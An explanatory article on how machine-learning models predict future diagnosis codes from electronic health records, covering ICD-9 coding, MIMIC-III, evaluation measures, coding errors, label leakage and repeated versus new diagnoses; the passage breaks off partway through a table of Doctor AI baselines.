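# Testing AI models that predict future diagnosis codes: do their predictions reflect real comorbidity?

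## How a model predicts diagnosis codes from past visits

In medical machine learning, a diagnosis prediction model takes the diagnoses that clinicians entered in a patient's record at earlier visits and predicts which diagnoses the record will contain later. The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record that a hospital or practice keeps of a patient's visits, diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 deep-learning studies and found that the next visit's diagnoses were the most common prediction target, accounting for 30 of 128 tasks.

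Comorbidity is the presence of several conditions in the same person. Diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease, for example, tend to occur together, often in a recognisable order. Part of the appeal of these models is that they might learn such patterns from many records and warn of a disease before a doctor finds it. But a model might also score well for reasons unrelated to comorbidity. To tell the difference, readers need to know what the models take as input, what they output, and how researchers score their predictions.

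### Visits, codes and groups of codes

A visit can be an office appointment or a hospital stay, and American coding rules use the word "encounter" for both. After each visit, providers and professional coders turn the written diagnoses into diagnosis codes, which are standard labels from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Older research mostly uses ICD-9-CM, the American version of the ninth revision, or ICD-9 for short.

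An ICD-9 code becomes more specific from left to right. The official rulebook, *ICD-9-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2011), from the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and National Center for Health Statistics, uses heart attack as an example. Codes 390 to 459 make up the chapter on the circulatory system. Within it, 410 is the category for acute myocardial infarction, or heart attack. A fourth digit gives the location (410.2 is the inferolateral wall of the heart) and a fifth gives the episode of care. For example, 410.71 means a subendocardial infarction, one confined to the inner layer of the heart wall, in its initial episode of care. Coders must use every digit that a category provides, so 410 alone is invalid on a patient's record. Two supplementary lists are outside the disease chapters. V codes cover circumstances other than illness that bring people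 into contact with health services, and E codes cover the external causes of injury and poisoning.

Many diagnosis codes occur too rarely for a model to learn from, so researchers usually merge them. The simplest way is to cut each code to its first three digits. Bai, Chanda and colleagues (2018), in *EHR phenotyping via jointly embedding medical concepts and words*, started with 6,984 distinct codes, dropped those that occurred fewer than five times, and cut the remaining 3,874 to three digits, which left 752 groups. For example, presenile dementia (290.1) and two forms of senile dementia (290.2 and 290.3) all became 290.

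The other common method is the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which groups codes by clinical meaning instead of by digits. It reduces over 14,000 diagnosis codes, according to *Clinical Classifications Software (CCS) for ICD-9-CM*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, to 285 categories, according to the National Library of Medicine. Papers that use CCS can still differ in their lists of possible answers. *EviCare* (2026) reports 285 categories for one widely used dataset, while *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026) reports 515 for the same dataset. The second figure may include procedures, since it is one less than the total of CCS's 285 diagnosis and 231 procedure categories.

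The United States used ICD-9 from 1979 until October 1, 2015, when all users switched to ICD-10. The new version has nearly five times as many diagnosis codes, according to the CDC's guide to the change, *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*.

### Why ICD-9 is still around: MIMIC-III

Researchers kept using ICD-9 after the switch largely because of one public dataset. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released the records of people treated in the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The data cover 38,597 adults and 49,785 adult admissions between 2001 and 2012, plus 7,870 newborns. Researchers can use the records for free after completing a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement, so different groups can test their models on the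 same patients. The records end three years before the switch, and their diagnosis codes, which come from billing, are all ICD-9.

MIMIC-III is still a standard benchmark. *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026) describes a language-model system instructed to predict exactly 20 ICD-9 codes for a MIMIC-III patient's next admission. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) reports results on both MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, which mixes ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes.

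Most patients in MIMIC-III can't be used for next-visit prediction, though. Bai and colleagues counted 46,518 patients, of whom 38,991 had only one admission and so no next visit to predict. Results on MIMIC-III therefore describe only the remaining sixth, who spent time in intensive care at one Boston hospital, survived, and returned.

### One patient, three visits

Our example patient is an invented 67-year-old woman. At her first visit, she has diabetes and high blood pressure. At the second, she is in hospital with a heart attack, and her doctors also record coronary artery disease. At the third, she has heart failure and a heart rhythm disorder as well as her earlier conditions. To keep the example small, we assume the model's vocabulary has only eight three-digit diagnosis categories.

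| Category | Condition | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 272 | Cholesterol and other lipid disorders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 401 | High blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 410 | Heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 414 | Chronic coronary disease | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 427 | Heart rhythm disorder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 428 | Heart failure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 486 | Pneumonia | 0 | 0 | 0 |

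Each visit column is an input vector, with a 1 for each code the visit contains and a 0 for every other code. Read downwards, visit 1 is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). In *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) treat a patient's visit history as a time-ordered series of such vectors, and the model must predict vector *t* + 1 from vectors 1 to *t*. The woman's record gives two prediction tasks, visit 2 from visit 1 and visit 3 from visits 1 and 2. For each task, the model produces a score for every code in the vocabulary, and sorting the scores gives a ranked list of predictions.

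### Three ways to get from history to prediction

The oldest of the three main designs is the recurrent network, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) used in *Doctor AI*. It was also the commonest in the review by Hama and colleagues, with 47 of the 84 studies against 22 for transformers. A recurrent network takes the visits one at a time and carries forward a running summary, a list of numbers known as the hidden state. For the invented patient it starts from a blank summary, compresses the vector of visit 1 into a shorter one, and merges the two. Then it does the same with visit 2. Ma and colleagues used a version with gates, in which the network calculates a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each entry of the summary and updates that entry as follows:

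new summary = *z* × old summary + (1 − *z*) × candidate from the current visit

The closer *z* is to 1, the more the summary keeps from past visits and the less it takes from the current one. A final layer converts the summary after visit 2 into one score per code. In the models of Ma and colleagues, these scores sum to 1 over the whole vocabulary, so they can rank codes but are not separate probabilities. For example, five diagnoses that are all certain could get only 0.2 each.

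This kind of memory helps only when patients have enough past visits to draw on. On MIMIC-III, where the study's patients averaged 2.66 visits, a plain network that used only the latest visit scored 0.694 on the team's measure for the top five predictions, against 0.662 for the basic recurrent network. On insurance claims from heart failure patients, who averaged about 69 visits, the recurrent network scored higher, 0.489 to 0.445.

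A transformer processes the whole history at once. It uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much weight to give each event when interpreting the others, so the heart attack at visit 2 can directly affect how it interprets the diabetes at visit 1, without passing through a running summary. In the version most relevant to next-visit prediction, it then outputs a probability for every code in a single pass, and these probabilities need not sum to 1. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, RAVEN, built from the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. RAVEN predicts all the codes in a visit together because they have no reliable order in time, and a model that predicted them one by one would have to learn an arbitrary order. To predict a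 disease two years ahead, the researchers add a marker for that date to the patient's history and combine the scores of all the codes that define the disease.

Generative models treat the record much as a language model treats text. The model computes probabilities for the next event, randomly draws one event according to them, adds it to the record and repeats until the simulated calendar reaches a chosen date. Each run produces only one possible future, so researchers run many and count how often a diagnosis appears. If heart failure appears in 35 of 100 simulations of the invented patient's next year, her estimated risk for that year is 35%. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, used hospital records from Tokyo to run 256 simulations of up to seven days from each of 103,579 starting points. The largest effort of 2025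 was Comet, which Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained on 118 million patients from American health systems.

Estimating risk by counting the sampled futures that contain a disease introduces sampling error. With 100 futures, the estimate of a true 35% risk has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The relative error is larger for rare diseases. If a patient's true risk is 1% and the researchers draw 64 futures, there is about a 53% chance (0.99 to the power 64) that the disease appears in none of them, which makes the estimated risk zero.

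Simulation has the advantage of showing how often two conditions occur together, which a list of separate probabilities does not. Suppose the transformer gives the woman a 35% chance of heart failure and a 12% chance of a rhythm disorder. We can't tell from those two numbers whether she would be likely to have both conditions or only one. With a hundred simulated futures, we can count how many include both.

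### Keeping the test patients apart

Before training, researchers split the patients into three groups. They use the training group to adjust the model's internal numbers, a smaller validation group to choose settings and decide when to stop, and a test group, which the model hasn't been exposed to, to calculate the final score. Gao and colleagues put 70% of their patients in the training group, 15% in the validation group and 15% in the test group, which had 193,237 patients.

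The training and test data must be split by patient, not by visit. If the invented woman's first exercise (predict visit 2) were used for training and her second (predict visit 3) for testing, the model would already have been fitted to her record. Since much of that record recurs at visit 3, memorising it would raise the test score. *ReLMem* (2026) therefore keeps all of a patient's visits in the same group. It also allows only one test exercise per patient, so that people with long histories do not dominate the score. Akagi and colleagues also split the data by time, training on records up to the end of 2022 and testing on patients new to the hospital's records who were admitted in 2023. This is closer to real use, where predictions always come later than the training data.

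### Marking the predictions

Suppose a transformer is given the woman's first two visits and returns the probabilities below for her third, which has five codes. Recall@k is the share of the recorded codes that are among the model's *k* highest-ranked predictions. Precision@k is the share of those *k* predictions that are correct.

| k | Prediction at rank k | Probability | Recorded at visit 3? | Recall@k | Precision@k |
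|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood pressure | 0.81 | Yes | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Diabetes | 0.78 | Yes | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | Chronic coronary disease | 0.66 | Yes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 4 | Lipid disorders | 0.41 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | Heart failure | 0.35 | Yes | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 | Heart attack | 0.22 | No | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
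| 7 | Pneumonia | 0.15 | No | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 8 | Heart rhythm disorder | 0.12 | Yes | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

Recall never falls as the list of predicted codes gets longer, and it reaches 1 when the list covers the whole vocabulary. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many codes the model had to choose from. Thirty random guesses would find about 18% of the right answers among the 171 broad groups that Ma and colleagues scored on MIMIC-III, but only about 4% among the 752 groups that Bai and colleagues used. As an example of current scores, *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* reports a recall@30 of 46.0% on MIMIC-III and 46.5% on MIMIC-IV.

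The names of the measures are not standard either. Ma and colleagues define precision@k as the number of correct predictions divided by *k* or by the number of recorded codes, whichever is smaller. For the invented patient at *k* = 8, this gives 5/5, while ordinary precision gives 5/8, or 0.63. When *k* is at least the number of recorded codes, the measure equals recall. *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* uses the same divisor but calls the measure accuracy. Papers also differ in whether they average over visits, over codes or over every recorded diagnosis, which can change the scores considerably.

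Recall@k and precision@k compare codes within one patient, whereas the other two common measures usually compare patients within one code. For example, suppose a model gives five test patients heart failure probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, and the second (the invented woman) and third later get the diagnosis. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets the diagnosis has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Pairing each of the two patients who get the diagnosis with each of the three who do not gives six pairs. The model ranks four of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

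AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes how precision changes as recall grows, moving down the same list from the top. The first true case is at rank 2, where precision is 1/2, and the second is at rank 3, where precision is 2/3. A common way to compute the area is to average these two precisions, which gives 0.58. Random guessing would score about the condition's prevalence, which is 2/5, or 0.40, in this small group.

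Most diseases are rare in real populations, so AUROC and AUPRC differ widely. For new heart failure within two years, RAVEN had an AUROC of 0.857 and an AUPRC of 0.078. The disease appeared in 1.1% of cases, so this AUPRC is about seven times what guessing would score. For pancreatic cancer, the AUROC was 0.693 and the AUPRC was 0.002, so a model can rank patients better than chance and still raise mostly false alarms.

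AUROC can also be used to compare designs. Across seven diseases at two years, RAVEN averaged 0.780, while three simulation-based models with 64 simulated futures per prediction averaged between 0.626 and 0.662. Sampling noise does not seem to explain the gap, because Gao and colleagues found almost no gain from raising the number of futures to 256. But Waxler and colleagues found that Comet, which also works by simulation, generally matched or beat single-purpose models across 78 tasks. The two studies used different patients, diseases and comparison models, so they do not settle which design predicts better.

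### Realistic records and correct forecasts

All these measures test whether predictions match a particular patient's later record. Simulated futures can also be checked by how often events occur across many patients. Waxler and colleagues used Comet to generate 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients. They then compared how often each event occurred, and how often pairs of events occurred together, with the same patients' real next year. The simulated and real frequencies agreed strongly. They rightly tested the prediction of named diseases separately.

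A model that predicts diagnosis codes has to be tested separately on whether its output looks like real patients' records and whether it predicts what happens to each patient, because a score on one test is no evidence of how it would do on the other. Suppose someone shuffled the real futures of 20,000 patients at random, so that a woman who had a heart attack was assigned a teenager's sprained ankle. Each disease, and each combination of diseases, would be exactly as common as in life, but the records would be worthless as forecasts for individuals. Conversely, a model could give every patient a sound probability for each disease, but if someone drew the diseases independently of one another, the results could include combinations that doctors hardly ever see.

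## What a recorded code says about a patient's disease

Recall, precision, AUROC and AUPRC are all calculated by treating the codes in a patient's record as the right answers. But several steps lead to a code: a person falls ill, a doctor recognises the illness and writes it down, and a coder or billing system turns the note into a code for that visit. The process can go wrong at any step, so having a disease, having a diagnosis, having the code somewhere in the record and having it at a particular visit are four different things. In each of the invented cases below, the process goes wrong at a different step.

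| Case | Has the disease? | Has a diagnosis? | Code anywhere in the record? | Code at this visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, entered to justify a heart scan that turns out normal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-standing high blood pressure, left out during a busy heart attack admission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diabetes that began five years before the first blood sugar test | Yes | No | No | No |
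| Knee arthritis, at a visit that the practice bills under the patient's diabetes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A code that a doctor enters to justify a test is the same as the code for a confirmed disease. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* used Brazilian public health records to model who would be diagnosed with heart failure in 2022. Because doctors can enter outpatient codes while they are still investigating, the study removed all records from the 12 months before each patient's first heart failure code.

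Researchers can also create false cases when they turn codes into labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) reports an audit of a chest X-ray dataset whose disease labels came from a keyword search of MIMIC-IV code titles. The search counted codes for family history, screening and vaccination as disease, and its search for lung cancer matched codes for malignant tumours anywhere in the body.

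The same audit shows that the labels depend heavily on which visit the codes come from. Each patient's labels came from a single admission, but only 36.0% of the X-rays belonged to that admission. When the auditors relabelled every X-ray using codes from its own admission, 13% to 56% of the positive labels became negative, depending on the disease. Some of these changes are real, since infections clear up. But a chronic disease can also go uncoded while the patient still has it, and Hama and colleagues warn that a single appointment is more likely to produce codes for acute conditions than for chronic ones.

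Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that the date on a diabetes code is when the doctor made the diagnosis, not when the disease began. A model that predicts a first diabetes code may therefore be predicting when the patient has a blood test. The billing code for a visit can also depend more on reimbursement rules than on why the patient came. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which new diagnoses related to depression rose sharply once clinics had a financial reason to look for depression. Presumably not all of that rise reflected new cases of the illness.

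### How often codes are missing or wrong

MIMIC-III has never been fully recoded. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) estimates that having two coders go through all 52,726 admissions would cost about $316,000. The team instead used the lists of discharge diagnoses found in 92% of discharge summaries. They ran MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text, over these lists to look for the 400 most common codes, then compared the results with the codes in the database. A PhD student and a qualified coder checked a sample of the apparent omissions and judged about 88% of them to be real omissions. The team dropped any code that failed this check.

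Among the ten most frequent codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences may have been missing. The most common code, unspecified high blood pressure, had 3,312 possible omissions, or 16%. If those omissions are real, a model that identified high blood pressure perfectly would still be marked wrong for about one in seven patients who had it.

These figures could be too high or too low. MedCAT might find "septicemia" in the discharge list when the coders had correctly used a more specific code, based on details elsewhere in the notes. But it could not find diseases that doctors mentioned only in other parts of the notes.

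Apparent omissions were also more common when the discharge list was longer, with a correlation of 0.504. Searle and colleagues conclude that coders miss more codes in complex cases. This is plausible because coders work to tight schedules, but a longer list also gives the program more chances to flag an omission wrongly. If they are right, the records are least complete for patients with many conditions, who matter most for studying comorbidity.

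Coding quality varies just as much elsewhere. Searle and colleagues cite two evaluations of British hospitals, one with accuracy between 50% and 98% and the other with error rates between 1% and 45.8%. Coding quality also depends on the disease. *Utility of medical record diagnostic codes to ascertain attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* concludes that codes can identify children with ADHD, although they miss some cases and some codes have no support in the rest of the record. The codes for learning disabilities were unusable.

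Laboratory results allow a more direct check, because an abnormal result, such as a low platelet count, stays in the record whether or not anyone codes it. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with test results for seven conditions, including anaemia, acute kidney injury and high potassium. The data covered about 244,000 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto and to Stanford's children's and adult hospitals. On average, only 20.3% of admissions with the abnormal result had a matching code (sensitivity), while 98.4% of admissions without it had no such code (specificity).

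Some of the gap may come from mildly abnormal results that didn't warrant a code, but severe results often had no code either. In Toronto, 2,328 admissions had a severely low platelet count, and only 192 admissions had a code for low platelets at any level of severity. Even if all 192 were severe cases, more than nine in ten severe cases had no code.

A highly specific code can still be unreliable when the condition is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 admissions have a condition, and the codes perform at the averages above. About 100 of the 500 get a code, but so do about 150 of the other 9,500, so most of the codes belong to patients with normal results. Some of those 150 codes could still be right, for example if treatment was keeping a known condition under control.

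Hospitals also differ in how readily they code the same finding. Platelet counts were at least mildly low in 15.6% of admissions at Stanford's children's hospital and 11.9% in Toronto. But 8.7% of the Stanford admissions had a code for low platelets, compared with 0.3% in Toronto. A model trained on the Stanford codes would seem to predict far too many cases in Toronto, even if it correctly identified which patients had low platelet counts.

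It therefore matters where a model's training data came from. The intensive care patients in MIMIC-III are sicker than a general hospital population. Papers often don't make the source clear. In a review of 84 studies, Hama and colleagues found no clear report of the clinical setting in 52 of 92 cases (57%). There were more cases than studies, probably because some studies used several datasets. The review rated 59 of the 84 studies (70%) at high risk of bias, mostly because of weaknesses in their analysis. Only seven tested whether the model still worked for patients from a later period or another site.

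### Tests and visits as signs of illness

Records show what doctors suspected as well as what they found. Agniel and colleagues studied this in 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals during one year. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, they found a significant association between whether the test was ordered, regardless of the result, and whether the patient was alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival better than the result did.

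White blood cell counts show why. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am. Among patients tested at 4 pm, it was 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. The 4 am patients had lower survival because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, not because the hour itself affects health.

Sicker patients also have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in *Hidden in plain sight*. Those classed as having life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. Such differences in recording can produce patterns that look biological. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar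 that came at least partly from sampling the sickest patients more intensively.

A model can predict outcomes fairly well from doctors' decisions alone. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. Using only demographic data, information available at admission and the first day's charges, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results that used full records. The models had no test results or vital signs, but a charge for an intensive treatment reflects a doctor's judgment that the patient is very ill.

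It is less clear how far this applies to models that use only diagnosis codes. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier work that found relatively little predictive value in the timing of codes, and suggest that test orders may reveal more of a doctor's worries than the final diagnoses do. The number of visits could still matter. Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026), in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*, used Austrian hospital records to compare a transformer with a simpler model based on age, sex and a standard comorbidity score. They took patients to whom the simpler model gave the same risk and split them by how much the transformer raised or lowered it. Patients whose risk it raised most had averaged 5.12 earlier hospital visits, compared with 3.21 for those whose risk it lowered most. Over the next five years, 60.6% of the first group and 48.6%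 of the second either died in hospital or received diagnoses from two disease groups new to their records.

The transformer was therefore detecting a real signal, but people who go to hospital more often also have more chances to receive new codes. Ledebur and colleagues partly checked for this by giving both models the time since the last admission. The transformer still did slightly better (AUROC 0.729 against 0.724), so recent hospital contact does not explain the difference. The check did not adjust for the number of visits.

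Treatment orders can mislead a model in a similar way. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a generative model of intensive care records and tested it by adding treatments to patients' histories. For the measurement that a treatment is meant to correct, adding the opposite treatment moved the forecast in the same direction as adding the right one. This would be expected if the model uses an order mainly as a sign that the patient is ill.

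### Label leakage

Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after the patient has left. If researchers use those codes as inputs to predict something in the same stay, the model receives information that nobody had at the time. This is called label leakage. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Early in the stay, the only diagnosis available is abdominal pain, but the final list of codes includes everything that followed.

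To measure the effect, Ramadan and colleagues trained three standard models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other parts of the record. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes most strongly associated with death.

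One model also relied on a code for a superficial corneal injury, which has no obvious connection to death. The researchers suspect that doctors record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

Leakage of this kind is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, even though the documentation for both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV warns against it. The review did not measure how much this improved each study's results, and the improvement may be small where the codes describe only chronic conditions that doctors already knew about.

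*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed what happens when such a model loses access to the leaked codes. Two models predicted, six hours after admission, which patients would die by the day after discharge, using data from 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who had stayed in hospital for at least three days. One model used only information available at six hours. The other also received all the diagnoses from the stay, backdated to admission.

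| Training data | Test data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at six hours | Available at six hours | 0.829 | 0.222 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Available at six hours | 0.642 | 0.071 |

The model scores very well when backdated diagnoses are included in both training and testing. When it is given only the data a hospital would have at six hours, it does much worse than the model trained without them, presumably because it learned to depend on codes that are now missing. Leakage therefore makes the model's predictions worse as well as inflating its score.

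Inputs other than diagnosis codes can also cause leakage. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study of deaths in intensive care, left out diagnosis codes because they have no timestamps in MIMIC-IV. An audit in that study found that an earlier version of the model had received each patient's total length of stay, which is not known until discharge.

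American hospitals mark which conditions were present on admission, but coders add those marks after assigning the codes, so the marks don't show that a code was available at admission. Timestamps can also mislead. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 and dates it 8:20, the estimated time of the visit. A model that relies on the earlier time would use the observation almost two hours before it was in the system.

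Next-visit prediction avoids the main problem if all the inputs come from earlier visits. *THCM-CAL* (2025), for example, predicts the codes of a patient's last visit from the visits before it and leaves out discharge summaries, which often name the diagnoses. In TWICE, Lyu and colleagues placed each stay's diagnoses at the time of discharge, so the model could not use them earlier. Even codes from past visits need care, because hospitals may revise them during disputes with insurers.

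### Does a matching code mean the model foresaw the disease?

The model ranked heart failure fifth among its predictions for the invented 67-year-old woman, and she had a heart failure code at her third visit. Concluding that the model foresaw her disease requires several assumptions that the matching code can't confirm.

A patient with a heart failure code may not have heart failure. A doctor might have entered the code while waiting for a scan that turned out to be normal. Checking the diagnosis takes evidence from outside the code list, such as the scan report or a specialist's notes.

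Even if she has the disease, the model forecast it only if it began after the prediction. She may already have had a weak heart at her second visit, when she was in hospital with a heart attack. In that case, the model detected an existing disease that had not yet been coded, which could still be very useful to her doctors. A gap of 12 months, as in *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, makes it less likely that a doctor was already investigating, but some people have a disease for longer than that before anyone notices.

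Some benchmark tasks do not separate recognizing existing conditions from forecasting new ones. In *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026), the model receives data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay and predicts the codes for the whole hospital admission, including conditions the patient may have had on arrival. *LLM4EHR* (2026) uses a standard test in which models identify 25 acute conditions. The original version of that test gives the model data from the entire intensive care stay, so a correct answer is a retrospective diagnosis.

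The argument also depends on the model's inputs being available before the third visit. This was true for the invented woman, because the model used only her first two visits. If it had also received her medications from the third visit, a new prescription for heart failure could have revealed the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

Finally, the prediction has to depend on something about her illness. A model could rank heart failure highly because it is common among people her age, or because patients with several recent visits tend to receive more codes of every kind. Two diseases can also seem related only because the same clinic records both. Neither a single match nor a high average score can rule out any of these explanations.

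The same doubts apply when a prediction doesn't match the recorded codes. The model gave the woman a 41% chance of a lipid disorder, and her precision score fell because the code was absent at visit 3. If she had been taking medicine for high cholesterol for years and the coders left out the code, the prediction lowered her score even though it was right about her health.

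## Repeating an old diagnosis and predicting a new one

Doctors record chronic diseases at visit after visit, so a model can predict many of the next visit's codes by copying old ones. The invented 67-year-old woman had four codes on record before her third visit: diabetes, high blood pressure, heart attack and chronic coronary disease. Three of them were among that visit's five codes, so a rule that copies her whole record has a recall of 0.6 without any medical knowledge. The transformer's top five predictions had a recall of 0.8 because they also included one new code, heart failure.

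### What counts as a new diagnosis

Let *H* be the set of all codes in a patient's record at the time of prediction, and *Y* the set of codes that appear in the predicted period. A code in *Y* is a repeated diagnosis if it is also in *H* and a new diagnosis if it is not. At the woman's third visit, heart failure and the heart rhythm disorder are new and the other three codes are repeated.

This definition is exact for codes but only approximate for diseases, partly because doctors may give a known disease a more specific code. For example, Choi and colleagues count 70 subcategories of pulmonary tuberculosis, which is category 011 in ICD-9. If a patient's code changes from one subcategory to another, the diagnosis counts as new in a vocabulary of full codes but as repeated in a vocabulary of three-digit categories.

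Broad groups avoid this problem but can hide real changes. Gao and colleagues define dementia by a long list of codes and drugs that includes mild cognitive impairment. If a patient with mild cognitive impairment later develops Alzheimer's disease, their test does not count it as new.

A change of coding system can also make an old disease look new. *EviCare* groups the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III into 285 categories, but those in MIMIC-IV, which mixes ICD-9 and ICD-10, into 842. Some diseases may therefore have separate categories for ICD-9 and ICD-10. If so, a patient's diabetes could be counted as a new diagnosis because the hospital switched to ICD-10 between two visits.

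A recurrence creates the opposite error. If a patient recovers from pneumonia and catches it again two years later, the second infection is a new illness with a repeated code. Researchers could treat a code as new again after, say, two years without it, but then a chronic disease that coders left out for two years would also count as new. Gao and colleagues test RAVEN only on the first recorded occurrence of each disease, so their test doesn't measure whether it can predict a second heart attack.

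Finally, another hospital may have been the first to code the disease. Suppose a man who has had diabetes for 20 years moves to a new city. His first visit there is for a sprained ankle, and his diabetes isn't coded until his second. The definition above would count the diabetes as new. A model given his prescriptions could predict the code from his insulin, and this would count as correctly predicting a new disease.

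Lyu and colleagues reduce this problem in their tests of TWICE, the model of intensive care records. They count a diagnosis as new only if it is missing from both the patient's earlier admissions and the problem list, where clinicians record known conditions. This helps when a doctor has asked about the patient's past and written down the answer.

### Why copying scores well

Suppose ten codes are recorded at a patient's next visit, eight of which are already in the patient's record. One model copies the eight old codes. Another correctly predicts six of the old codes and one of the two new ones.

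| Model | Repeated codes predicted | New codes predicted | Recall on repeated | Recall on new | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the record | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Predicts some of each | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The copying model scores higher but predicts only diagnoses that are already in the record. The other model misses two conditions that the doctor can look up, but it predicts one that nobody has diagnosed yet. If one new diagnosis is worth *v* repeated ones, the second model is more useful when 6 + *v* is greater than 8, which means a new diagnosis must be worth more than two repeated ones. For early detection, it is very likely worth at least two.

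Overall recall is a weighted average of the two separate recalls:

overall recall = (share repeated × recall on repeated) + (share new × recall on new)

For the second model, the total is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. When only a fifth of the codes are new, predicting every new diagnosis correctly adds just 0.2 to the total. A developer who wants a higher score therefore has more to gain from improving predictions of repeated diagnoses.

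The share of new diagnoses differs between datasets. *EviCare* reports an average of 12.08 diagnosis categories per visit in MIMIC-III, 6.15 of them new, and 11.30 in MIMIC-IV, 4.82 of them new. If these averages include first visits, where every code is new by definition, the share at later visits is lower than they imply. In Lyu and colleagues' test of discharge diagnoses, about 47% of the recorded diagnoses in common groups were new.

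Researchers can also score new diagnoses in two ways, and the results are not comparable. They can keep the model's original list and count the new diagnoses near the top, or delete all known diagnoses first and rank only what is left, as *EviCare* does. The woman's three highest-ranked predictions were all repeats, so her recall@3 on new diagnoses is 0 with the original list. Once the known diagnoses are deleted, the top three are lipid disorders, heart failure and pneumonia, and the recall is 1/2, even though the model and its probabilities are the same.

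### Doctor AI and its baselines

Doctor AI, an early model, illustrates how much repeating a patient's past codes can contribute to a high score. Choi and colleagues trained this recurrent network on the records of 263,706 primary care patients of Sutter Health in California, who averaged 54.61 visits each. It predicted which of 1,183 three-digit ICD-9 categories would appear at the next visit. The researchers compared it with two rules that need no training, one that repeats the codes from the patient's last visit and one that lists the patient's most frequent past codes. They also compared it with two simpler models trained on up to five past visits.

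| Method | Recall@30 for diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Codes from the last visit | 29.2% |
| Logistic regression | 60.8% |
| Simple neural network | 64.0% |
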